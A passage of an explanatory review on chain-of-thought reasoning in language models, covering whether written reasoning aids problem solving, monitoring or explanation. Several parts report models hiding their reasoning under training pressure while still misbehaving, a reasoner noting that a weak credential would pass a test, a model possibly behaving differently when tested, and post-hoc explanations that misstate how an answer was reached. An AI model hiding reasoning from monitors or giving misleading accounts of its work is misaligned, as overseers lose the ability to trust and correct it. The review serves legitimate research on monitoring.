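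Wei and colleagues got a similar effect without any training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt before a new question. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after examples that gave only answers, but after worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% and that of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model trained for the task and paired with a second model that checked its answers.

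They also tested variations of the method on LaMDA, an older Google model, to find out which part was responsible for the improvement. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It solved 5.4% when it wrote only an equation before the answer, 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when it gave the reasoning after the answer.

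The dots' failure to help fits the argument about serial computation. Each dot starts a new pass, but it carries no result forward because it is the same whatever the last pass computed. Reasoning written after the answer also didn't help the solver. That result matters more for the dispute about purpose, because such text can still inform a reader, as the login agent's later reply to a colleague might.

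Li and colleagues note two findings that seem to support the opposite conclusion. Models improve when a prompt merely tells them to think step by step, and examples with incorrect steps can also help, which suggests that the form of the text matters at least as much as its content. But these findings are about the text in the prompt. A model can learn to write steps from an example that contains a mistake, and the steps it then writes for its own problem may be correct.

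Wei and colleagues already included a planning test, in which the model had to turn a request into a sequence of actions from a robot's fixed list. In one worked example, the user wanted a snack that wasn't a fruit. The reasoning was that an energy bar would do, and the plan told the robot to find it, pick it up, find the user and put it down. PaLM's plans were correct 80.8% of the time without reasoning, 83.3% when it wrote the reasoning after the plan, and 91.7% when it wrote the reasoning first. The test had only 120 requests, but it shows that chain of thought was improving robot plans from the start.

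### Rewarding only the answer

Nye and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might teach models to use a scratchpad without demonstrations, if it rewarded correct answers and gave less reward for longer scratchpads. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained at scale to reason at length before answering. A few months later, DeepSeek published a detailed account of how outcome-based reinforcement learning can produce such a model.

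DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a model that had learned to predict text but had not been specially trained on worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a simple format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward favored length. It also began to recheck its work, drop approaches that weren't working and try others.

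DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best single piece of evidence for the problem-solving view. DeepSeek did not reward the model for explaining itself to anyone, but it learned to write long reasoning because the reasoning led to correct answers. Readers found that R1-Zero switched between languages, and DeepSeek had to add a separate reward to make R1's text easier to read.

Some of what a reasoning model writes may help neither the model nor its readers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) contains a proof, for a simplified model of reasoning, that rewarding correct answers without regard to length leads to overthinking. If one more check might catch a mistake and isn't penalized, the reward gives the model no reason to stop, and in practice it stops only at the limit on how much text it can handle. Models trained by distillation on such text also learn to overthink. Nye and colleagues' proposal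 to reward longer scratchpads less would have discouraged this.

### Thinking between actions

Unlike a model solving a word puzzle, an agent has to deal with a situation that changes as it works. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. The login agent does the same when it decides to check the retry code, opens the file and uses what it finds there.

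On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent completed 71% of the tasks with the best ReAct prompt, compared with 45% with the best prompt that used only actions. On a simulated shopping site, the success rates were 40% and about 30%. The thoughts appeared to help the agent break its goal into parts, keep track of what it had done and recover when something went wrong. Most later language-model agents use some version of this loop of thoughts and actions.

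Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University doubted that the thoughts were responsible. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati changed the position and content of the thoughts in the examples, and even replaced useful guidance with placebo text. These changes had little effect on performance, which depended much more on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. Small differences, such as synonyms for the names of objects, could make an agent fail. This suggests that the agents were largely copying the pattern of a similar solved task, and that the thoughts contributed little.

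If that is right, it weakens the oversight view as much as the problem-solving view, because thoughts that have no effect on an agent's actions don't help it plan and do little to help a monitor predict what it will do.

Results from Anthropic's "think" tool partly support this view. The tool, published in March 2025, gives an agent a place to write down a thought in the middle of a task, for instance after another tool returns a long result. It doesn't fetch information or change anything. Anthropic tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a simulated airline help desk, where the agent had to follow detailed rules about bookings and refunds. The success rate on a single attempt was 37% without the tool, about 40% with it, and 57% when Anthropic also added examples of how to reason about the airline's rules.

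Most of the improvement on these tasks came from guidance on what to think about, and space to think helped little by itself. On an easier set of retail tasks, the tool alone raised success from about 78% to 81%. Anthropic has since recommended its models' built-in thinking over the separate tool for most uses.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested much more directly whether an agent's reasoning controls what it does. Their agent has to move log files into an archive without touching any that are locked. Occasionally, a background job flips the lock on one of the files and reports which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work this out by combining several earlier events in the record.

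When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, about 2% did. Keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt as well made almost no difference in eight-turn episodes, but it cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7% in longer ones. Old notes did harm in one test, where the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before an event locked it. When it didn't reason again, the agent moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its notes and in 10 if it couldn't.

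The content of the reasoning mattered. On a fixed set of saved situations, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of attempts without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an equal length of dots left the rate at 47%. Even an accurate table of which files were locked lowered it only to 32%, so the reasoning must do more than supply the facts, and it seems to also connect them to what the agent is allowed to do.

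Mouseli and Moayedi then swapped the reasoning between pairs of situations that differed in a single lock. The agent never moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning written for the situation in which the file was unlocked. It still had the correct information in those cases.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent's thoughts don't affect what it does, but they don't refute Kambhampati's group. In ALFWorld, a prompt could contain an example so close to the task that copying it was enough, whereas no fixed pattern works when the locks keep changing. The models also differ, since Qwen3 learned to reason in training and the ReAct agents got their thoughts from examples in a prompt. The safest conclusion is that reasoning guides an agent when the right action depends on something it has to work out at that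 moment. However, the file task is small, and both models tested came from the same developer.

Reasoning that guides action in this way is also useful for monitoring, so the problem-solving view and the argument from necessity have this point in common.

They differ on what happens to the text afterwards. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 80 long tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. The agent produced new reasoning at every step, but in one version the researchers deleted its past reasoning and kept only its actions and their results. The average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8, and the agent used 63% fewer tokens. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a written workspace grows with the computation and can become difficult to use reliably, which is one possible reason for the improvement.

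The rise in the average calls for some caution, because security tasks gained 23 points while coding tasks didn't change. When Wang and colleagues ran 260 tasks with a gentler method that deleted only the more predictable passages, scores rose again on security tasks but fell slightly in the other three categories. These results are better evidence that agents can work without most of their old reasoning than that keeping it hurts their performance.

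Controlled tests showed that an agent needs its past reasoning only until it has recorded its conclusions elsewhere. In one test, deleting all the past reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675, while keeping only the latest piece preserved the score. But once the agent had written the relevant code to a file, clearing its reasoning made no difference.

The login agent can therefore forget its reasoning once it has edited auth.py, because the file now contains the decision. The file doesn't record why the agent rejected the day-long credential, though, and the colleague who asks a week later needs that reason. Old reasoning is mainly useful to people, so a developer who wants reviewers to have it must save it deliberately. It is also useful as training data. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a web agent trained on another model's records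 succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 33.6% when the reasoning was left out of those records.

### Where the gains run out

Wei and colleagues found early on that writing out steps doesn't help with every model or task. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters mostly got worse, because they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step arithmetic with or without a chain of thought. On a test of everyday common sense, a chain of thought raised PaLM's score by less than two points and lowered GPT-3's by six.

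Sprague and colleagues confirmed this on a larger scale in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024). They combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The large gains were almost all in math, formal logic and other symbolic tasks. On MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of academic subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. These models relied on prompting and came before reasoning models were widespread, so the range of tasks that benefit may have changed since. But the results fit the serial-computation argument, since recalling a fact or making a quick judgment doesn't take a long series of dependent steps.

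The problem-solving view doesn't cover questions that a model answers equally well without writing out its reasoning. For those questions, better performance is no reason to train the model to explain, so any benefit must go to a reader.

Agents can also think too much. In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Cuadron, Li and colleagues examined about 4,000 attempts by agents to fix problems in real software. Some agents kept planning instead of acting. Others issued a string of commands without waiting for the result of the first, or gave up because they concluded that a fix would fail. Agents that relied more on their own reasoning and less on feedback from the software solved fewer problems. This could be partly because hard problems cause both long deliberation and failure. But picking whichever of two attempts showed less overthinking improved results by almost 30%, and cost 43% less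 than running the model at high reasoning effort.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that the best amount of reasoning varied with task difficulty and that more reasoning didn't reliably raise the score. Serial computation can only use information the agent already has. If the login agent doesn't know what the retry code does, it will learn more from opening the file than from another thousand words of reasoning.

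## The view that reasoning and explaining are separate skills

Some researchers think language models should work the way mathematicians do, who solve a problem on scratch paper in whatever notation suits them and then write a proof that others can follow. They see text that helps a model think and text that helps a person understand as different products, so they don't expect a single answer about which purpose explanation training serves. They would train the two separately.

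### The case for decoupling

Kambhampati's group, which also doubted that the thoughts of ReAct agents had much effect, states this view most bluntly. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) point out that people who want chains of thought to be faithful explanations and people who deny that they are both assume the text is meant for the user. Bhambri and colleagues reject that assumption and recommend that developers use chains of thought only to improve performance and work separately on explanations for users. Their main evidence is that, for most of the small models they tried, the reasoning that was best for training was also the reasoning that readers found hardest to follow.

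The recommendation goes further than the experiment supports. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the study's explanations from the chains of thought of DeepSeek's R1, so they weren't independent of the reasoning. The prompt also told GPT-4o-mini that the answer was correct. An explanation written this way may be pleasant to read, but it won't do much to help a user decide whether the answer is right. The readers in the study were also all people, and text that people find tiring may not be a problem for a monitor that is itself a model.

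In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) worry more about misplaced trust. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Their standard for a faithful explanation is close to the authentic reasoning that Lanham wanted, except that the steps must also be sound. A step explains nothing if someone could replace it with its opposite and the model would still give the same answer.

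People who hold this view suspect that a transformer can rarely put everything relevant into words. A model dividing 24 by 3 may recall the answer, recognize the 8 times table and do the calculation at the same time. A sentence can only describe one of these routes, so the written explanation will usually leave something out.

But Barez and colleagues would keep using chains of thought to communicate with people, and would add tests of whether the text influenced the answer. A researcher could delete or reword a step and see whether the answer changes, or could alter the internal activity behind that step. Researchers could also train a second model to distinguish the reasoning a model really used from a plausible decoy. The paper doesn't ask developers to train explanation separately, and its proposals are compatible with one text serving both the model and its readers, so it supports decoupling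 less than its title suggests.

Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that one popular test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. The test plants a hint in the question and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the text doesn't mention it. They argue that any account in sentences must compress what a network does in parallel. This is also a problem for decoupling, since an explanation written separately would have to compress just as much.

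### One model to reason, another to answer

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, proposed splitting the job between two models, one that reasons and one that reads that reasoning and writes the answer. He calls the first the "shoggoth", after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the second the "face". Training on what people like to hear can then teach the face tact, and perhaps spin, but it puts much less pressure on the shoggoth to learn either. In the login example, the shoggoth would write down that a day-long credential would pass the test, and the face would decide whether to tell the user.

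Both Kokotajlo and Bhambri's group want the reasoning and the explanation to be separate texts, but they disagree about who should read the reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues would treat it purely as a tool for performance, while Kokotajlo wants developers to leave it unpolished so that overseers can learn from it.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's forum post *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* compared today's reasoning models to a child who has learned arithmetic by counting on fingers. Anyone watching the fingers can mostly tell which sums the child is doing, at least until somebody trains the child to do them silently. The commenter considered a model that reasons silently and then writes an English summary to be completely different. On this account, a separate explanation is useful alongside readable reasoning but is a poor replacement for it.

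Another commenter suggested repeating the split at every step of an agent's task. The agent would first think in private about what its overseer will approve of, then propose a step for the overseer to judge. Each step would earn its own reward, with no credit for what it makes possible later, so the agent would gain nothing from a trick spread over several steps. A monitor could read the private reasoning to look for tricks within a single step.

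*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, includes a version of this. In the more hopeful of its two endings, a company replaces a dangerous model with Safer-1, which thinks in English and isn't trained to make its thoughts look nice. On large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plans, explain them and carry them out. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the model it replaces. Those figures are guesses, and in the story the slowdown comes from the whole redesign, which also removes a memory that people can't read. Still, even supporters of this approach expect it to reduce performance somewhat.

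### What developers show to users

Developers already give different texts to different readers. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for programmers, says that users see the reasoning of models such as o3 only in summarized form, for safety. Anthropic's customers likewise get at most a summary or progress notes. *Reasoning models*, another OpenAI guide, suggests asking a model for a short opening message before its deeper reasoning, so that people don't wait too long to see something. That message is only for the user's benefit, since the model hasn't worked anything out yet.

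OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and run with their full reasoning visible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company put no direct training pressure on this reasoning because it had found that models under such pressure could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. Without that pressure, the reasoning can contain invented claims and language that breaks OpenAI's usual rules, so OpenAI tells developers not to show it to users without first filtering, moderating or summarizing it.

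The best practical argument for having one text for customers and another for the monitor is that training a shared text to suit customers may make it less useful for monitoring. A company has to care what its product says to customers, and the obvious way to control that is through training.

Keeping the reasoning free of such training takes discipline. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticizes Anthropic for several lapses and praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding them. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on being able to monitor reasoning, so protecting it wasn't a top priority for the company.

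The reasoning and the answer are also less separate than they look. As the programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026, gpt-oss writes both as a single stream of text, and software uses special markers to send the two parts to different places. Because the same network writes both, training aimed at the answer could still change how the model reasons.

Hiding the reasoning also hurts users. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post couldn't easily get OpenAI's o3-mini to do one seemingly simple part of a job. The commenter tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning was visible at the time, and immediately saw that the model needed more room to write out the procedure. OpenAI's token counts then suggested that o3-mini hadn't been writing enough. The commenter moved the work to Claude and concluded that visible reasoning is itself a capability gain for users. This is only one anecdote, but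 it counts against the advice to hide chains of thought from users entirely, because a polished summary might well have left out the detail that solved the problem.

### Training a model to explain itself

If explaining is a separate skill, it should be possible to train a model to explain without training it to solve anything. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, training models to answer three kinds of question about what happens inside a network.

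The first is what sort of text triggers a pattern of internal activity. If a pattern appears at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The second is what the model would output if researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a different input. A model completing "Paris is the capital of" might output "Italy" if it received some of the activity from "Rome is the capital of". The third is whether the model's answer would change if part of the question were missing.

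For the last two, Li and colleagues ran the experiment on the network, recorded what happened, and trained an explainer model to predict the result. Checking predictions against recorded results is a much better test than asking people whether an explanation sounds right. The table gives the share of predictions about Qwen3-8B that exactly matched the experimental result.

| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
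|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

In the hint test, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, which they chose so that the hint changed the model's answer about half the time. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. With training, a model that doesn't report using a hint can learn to predict when a hint will change its answer.

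The first kind of question is harder to score because the reference answers are descriptions that another AI system wrote. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade the explainer against those descriptions, then examined 100 answers graded zero. The explainer was clearly at fault in only about 27 of them, and bad reference descriptions accounted for more than 40.

Li and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a copy to answer questions about it, so strictly speaking, none of these models explains itself. The original's performance on other tasks therefore can't change, and their main tests score the copy's explanations, not its problem solving. This arrangement should appeal to anyone who wants oversight without stronger agents, because an agent could stay as capable as it was while people use a trained copy to learn what drives the agent's decisions.

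The results also give some support to the idea that explaining is a distinct skill. Llama-3.1-70B is larger and more capable than Llama-3.1-8B, but it was worse than a copy of the smaller model at describing that model's internal activity. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the smaller model, did about as well as the copy. Similar internals seem to matter more here than general ability, though general ability still helps. When the researchers repeated the test on Google's Gemma-2-9B, a version trained to follow instructions scored 57%, while a copy of the original scored 43%.

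But predicting whether a hint will change a multiple-choice answer is a much smaller task than explaining why an agent chose one repair over another. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods. Even this training may not serve overseers alone, since they also warn that a system that understands itself better might get better at deception, for instance by behaving one way in tests and another in real use.

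### Explanations written after the answer

A separate explanation often comes after the answer, like the login agent's reply to its colleague, and the model may then invent a respectable reason. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

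At a workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring in July 2026, an interpretability researcher asked the other participants to imagine a model that settles on its answer before it writes anything. The calculation is hidden, and it might be faulty even if the answer is correct. Should the model write a chain of thought anyway? Reactions varied, but participants generally thought this would be wrong or misleading, because a chain of thought is supposed to help cause the answer, and that the chain of thought should be empty here.

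The researcher then suggested having the model explain itself after answering. Such an explanation isn't presented as the process that produced the answer, so the earlier objection no longer applies. The suggestion still drew little enthusiasm. The researcher was unsure whether the explanations would be true, since people readily make up reasons for what they have done. Others seemed more bothered about having to adapt their monitors. Some participants wanted models to do all their thinking in text, which would leave nothing to explain afterwards. The researcher thought this was impossible, because every forward pass involves computation that doesn't appear in the tokens, and preferred to develop better tools for reading a model's internal states.

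The missing causal link matters less to users checking an answer than to overseers predicting what the model will do. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical model that reaches the right diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases, then justifies it from a textbook. If the textbook argument fits the patient's symptoms, a doctor has good support for the diagnosis however the model reached it, just as a reader can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician found it. But the argument is a bad guide to what the model will do with the next patient, and it could hide a bias in the matching. Overseers therefore need some evidence that the explanation is true of the model, such as the experiments Li and colleagues use.

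### Can the skill grow alone?

Explaining a solution well may take much of the same ability as finding it. To explain the login repair well, a writer has to know why a long-lived credential is dangerous and which part of the change a reviewer is likely to doubt. Barez and colleagues raise a similar problem with using a second model to criticize the first one's reasoning, because the critic needs as much knowledge as the model it is checking. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by making the explainer a copy of the planner, but the explainer can then plan as well as the planner can.

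A summarizer can be less capable than the solver because the steps are already written out. It still has to identify which steps mattered, which gets harder the further the work exceeds its own ability.

Explaining depends on reasoning, but mostly not the reverse. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at math without any reward for making itself understood, so a model's problem solving can improve while its explanations lag behind. It is harder to see how a model could keep getting better at explaining difficult solutions without coming to understand them. Developers can probably teach a capable model to explain more clearly or honestly, but they probably can't build an expert explainer that is poor at solving problems, except for narrow questions like the ones Li and colleagues asked.

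If the argument from necessity is right, the text a model must write to solve a hard task is also the text a monitor needs to read, and a cleaner version written afterwards could leave out what the monitor is meant to catch. The case for separating reasoning from explanation is therefore strongest for human users, who want something short and clear, and weakest for automated monitors watching an agent on a long, difficult task.

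## Does learning to explain make a model better at solving problems?

Practice at explaining can help people solve problems. Students who explain new material to themselves usually learn it better than students who only read it. Language models can learn from explanations too, but in some experiments they improve just as much when the explanations are wrong.

### Students who explain to themselves

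Worked examples in textbooks usually list the steps of a solution but leave out the reasons. In *Self explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) recorded what only eight students said aloud as they studied such examples in mechanics. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) reports that the four who later did better on the problems averaged 82% correct and had given 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had given 2.8.

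Good students may be more inclined to explain, so the 1994 study tested whether asking for explanations helps. Fourteen eighth-graders explained each sentence of a passage on the circulatory system, and ten others read the passage twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and 22 among those who reread. On the hardest questions, which depended on information the passage didn't state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The students who explained spent about twice as long on the passage, so extra study time may account for part of the difference.

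Chi and colleagues counted a remark as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text. For example, the passage said that the septum divides the heart, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. One student concluded that the septum is like a wall that keeps the two sides' blood from mixing, which the passage hadn't mentioned. A reader who doesn't work this out will struggle to say why a hole in the septum is harmful.

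Bisra and colleagues later pooled 69 comparisons between students who were prompted to explain and students who weren't. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, gives the average effect as g = 0.55, or a little over half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with prompts did better than about 71% of those without. The summary lists a larger effect for studying text (0.79) than for solving problems (0.48) or studying worked examples (0.36). According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, students who explained the material themselves also learned more than students who were given an explanation. The act of explaining therefore seems to help students learn more than they would from the explanation's content alone.

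*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found that self-explanation led to small to moderate gains on math tests given immediately afterwards, but found much less evidence of gains in ordinary classrooms or after a delay.

Explaining to somebody else doesn't reliably work better than explaining to oneself. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds who explained solutions to their mothers did better on new kinds of problem than children who explained the same solutions to themselves. But *Learning by writing explanations* (Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide, 2021) found no such advantage when students wrote for an imaginary classmate. In its first experiment, with 147 students, neither kind of explanation helped. In its second, with 50, only the students who wrote for themselves did better than the control groups at applying what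 they had learned.

Having a real listener may explain the difference. Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, compared students who prepared to teach and then taught with students who just studied. The advantage was 0.84 for teaching someone face to face, based on only four comparisons, and 0.48 for making a video or writing for an absent learner. Preparing to teach also seems to matter, because in two studies where students didn't know in advance that they would teach, teaching face to face was no better than talking to themselves.

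### Explanations as teaching material

A student who explains a physics example remembers some of it afterwards, but a model's parameters change only in training. An explanation it writes after training can therefore help only with the text that comes next. Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompts improved results in this way, so those gains don't show that a model learns anything lasting by explaining.

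Researchers can test whether explanations teach a model something by training it on them and then having it answer without writing any. In early work, scratchpad training didn't help Nye and colleagues' models when they had to answer directly, and training on hundreds of thousands of human explanations didn't improve the accuracy of e-SNLI networks that chose a label before explaining it.

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) had more success in *Tell me why!* with agents that move around a small simulated world. An agent had to pick the odd one out from a group of objects that could differ in color, shape, texture or position. During training, it also had to predict a sentence explaining its choice, such as that the choice was wrong because other objects had the same color. Agents that learned from rewards alone did badly on the harder versions of the task, while agents that also learned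 to predict explanations mastered them. The explanation came after the choice, so it could not have guided that choice, and the agents didn't need explanations after training.

In another of their experiments, the right object differed from the others in several features. Agents earned the same reward whichever feature they used, but each explanation mentioned only one. When the features later belonged to different objects, the agents tended to choose the object with the feature mentioned in the explanations. An explanation identifies what makes an answer right, which excludes other rules that would fit the answers alone.

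Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* A large model, PaLM, wrote a short rationale for each training question. A much smaller model then learned two tasks, giving the answer and writing the rationale, with a marker at the start of the input to show which one it should do. Training minimized a combined error:

> total error = error on the answer + λ × error on the rationale

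The number λ sets how much the rationales count in training. In use, the small model gave only the answer, so the rationales added no computation. On a difficult test of whether one passage follows from another, a model with 770 million parameters, trained with rationales on 80% of the available examples, beat PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Without rationales, the same small model couldn't match PaLM even when it trained on all the examples.

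Hsieh and colleagues also used the e-SNLI questions, and found that a small model could perform better when trained on an eighth of the data with rationales than on all of it without them. Their result probably differs from the 2018 one because their models had already learned language from a large body of text and could use the information in the rationales. The original e-SNLI networks started with little more than information about individual words.

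Learning from explanations can therefore improve a model's problem solving even if the model doesn't write any when it is used. But these explanations came from people or a stronger model, so the result doesn't show whether becoming better at explaining would also make a model better at solving problems.

### STaR

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", comes closer to this, because the model learns from explanations it writes itself. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 for cases where researchers have many questions with known answers but few worked solutions. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question, and the researchers train it on the rationales that led to correct answers.

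In one round, with numbers invented for illustration, a model might attempt 100 word problems and get 30 right. Its rationales for those 30 go into the training set. For each of the 70 failures, the researchers give the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for a rationale that leads to it, which the model produces for 20 of them. The researchers delete the hints, so that all 50 rationales look as if the model had solved the problems unaided, and retrain the original model on them. The retrained model gets 42 of the 100 problems right without hints, so the second round starts with 42 rationales instead of 30, including some for problems the model failed in the first round.

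Zelikman and colleagues used STaR to train a model with 6 billion parameters. It solved 10.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 5.8% for the same model trained on answers alone. But the STaR model also wrote out its reasoning during the test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from what it learned and how much from the extra calculation that writing allows.

The filter checks only the answer. In the invented round, three of the 30 successful rationales might contain two mistakes that cancel out, and STaR would still add them to the training set. Ten of the 70 failed rationales might be sound until a slip in the last line, and STaR would reject them. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, describe the reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models as the same idea extended to a much larger scale.

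Discarding reasoning that ends in a wrong answer may even be a mistake. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 pieces of model-written reasoning with training on only the 421 that ended in a correct answer. The full set gave better results on two math competitions, 50.0% against 43.3% on one and 53.3% against 33.3% on the other. This shows that failed reasoning can be worth training on, but not that wrong answers are as good as right ones, because the full set was more than twice as large and the filter had removed much of the long, exploratory work on hard problems.

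*Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly reports that training on model-written reasoning that ended in wrong answers could work better than training on correct solutions written by people. One proposed reason is that model-written text is closer to what the model being trained would write itself.

### Rewarding a model for teaching

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of Sakana AI trained a model to explain solutions. They noticed that developers often train a reasoning model to find answers, then use it mainly to write training material for other models. A human teacher doesn't have to discover a theorem to teach it, so the researchers gave their model both the question and the solution, and rewarded it for an explanation that helped a student model get from one to the other.

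The reward has two parts:

> reward = student's grasp of the solution − λ × size of the leaps in the explanation

For the first part, the student reads the question and the explanation, and the software measures the probability the student then gives each token of the correct solution. For the second, the software compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give each token of the explanation. The teacher has seen the solution, while the student has seen only the question and the explanation so far. A large difference means that step of the explanation makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

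One of their problems is to find the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is zero or more, which is every number from 4 upward. A teacher could maximize the first part of the reward by writing down that answer, but the second part would penalize it because the student would have had no reason to expect it at that point. A better explanation would be that the expression equals 4 when x is 0 and grows without limit from there. The student could have come up with each of those steps alone.

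Cetin and colleagues trained new students on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's explanations of about 17,000 problems. They compared them with students trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, a model nearly a hundred times larger than the teacher, after another model had tidied up that reasoning. The students' average scores on two sets of math problems and one set of graduate-level science problems were as follows.

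| Student | Before training | Trained on R1's reasoning | Trained on the teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The advantage over R1 is small, and one of the math sets has only 30 problems. But a small teacher did at least as well as a huge one, even when the student was more than four times the small teacher's size.

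Cetin and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model in the usual way, with rewards for correct answers, and used its reasoning to prepare a student for reinforcement learning. After that training, the student scored 38.6%, slightly below the 40.8% of a student with no preparation. The score rose to 43.9% when GPT-4.1-mini cleaned up the reasoning first, and to 50.5% when the explanations came from the model trained to teach. Both teachers started from the same model, so training for correct answers had not made the solver a good teacher.

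The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The teacher had never trained on the game, but students that learned from its explanations did better than a model trained directly on the game with reinforcement learning.

This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether skill at explaining improves problem solving, but the main results cover only how well the students solve problems, not whether the teacher got better at solving them. Cetin and colleagues describe their small teachers as "unable to effectively solve problems from scratch". They suggest that a single model could take both roles, explaining solutions it is given and then learning from its own explanations, but they leave this for later work.

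The results qualify the idea that an expert explainer must also be an expert solver. When given the solution, a fairly weak model can learn to write explanations that improve a stronger one. A model that explains an agent's repairs might benefit in the same way, since the agent has already produced the repair. However, the teacher's solutions were known to be correct, whereas a reviewer usually wants an explanation because the repair might be wrong.

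### Training on the wrong steps

If explanations help because they teach a model how to reason, wrong explanations ought to help much less. Kambhampati's research group tested this with mazes, where software can check every step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The training text included a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* always explores next the cell n with the lowest value of

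> f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and h(n) is an estimate of how many remain. The log records each cell as the algorithm adds it to its list or finishes with it.

For one set of models, the researchers shuffled the logs among the problems, so each maze's correct path came after a log of a search through a different maze. This is like training the login agent on notes about a billing fault followed by the correct repair for the login.

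Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, and models trained on correct logs solved 79.9%. Models trained on wrong logs solved 83.3%, although none of the logs they wrote fitted the maze they were solving. With a second way of generating mazes, the difference was larger, at 56.2% for correct logs and 89.1% for wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on correct paths then raised the 79.9% score for correct logs to 89.6% and the 83.3% score for wrong logs to 99.5%, but the logs written by the model trained on wrong logs were still all invalid.

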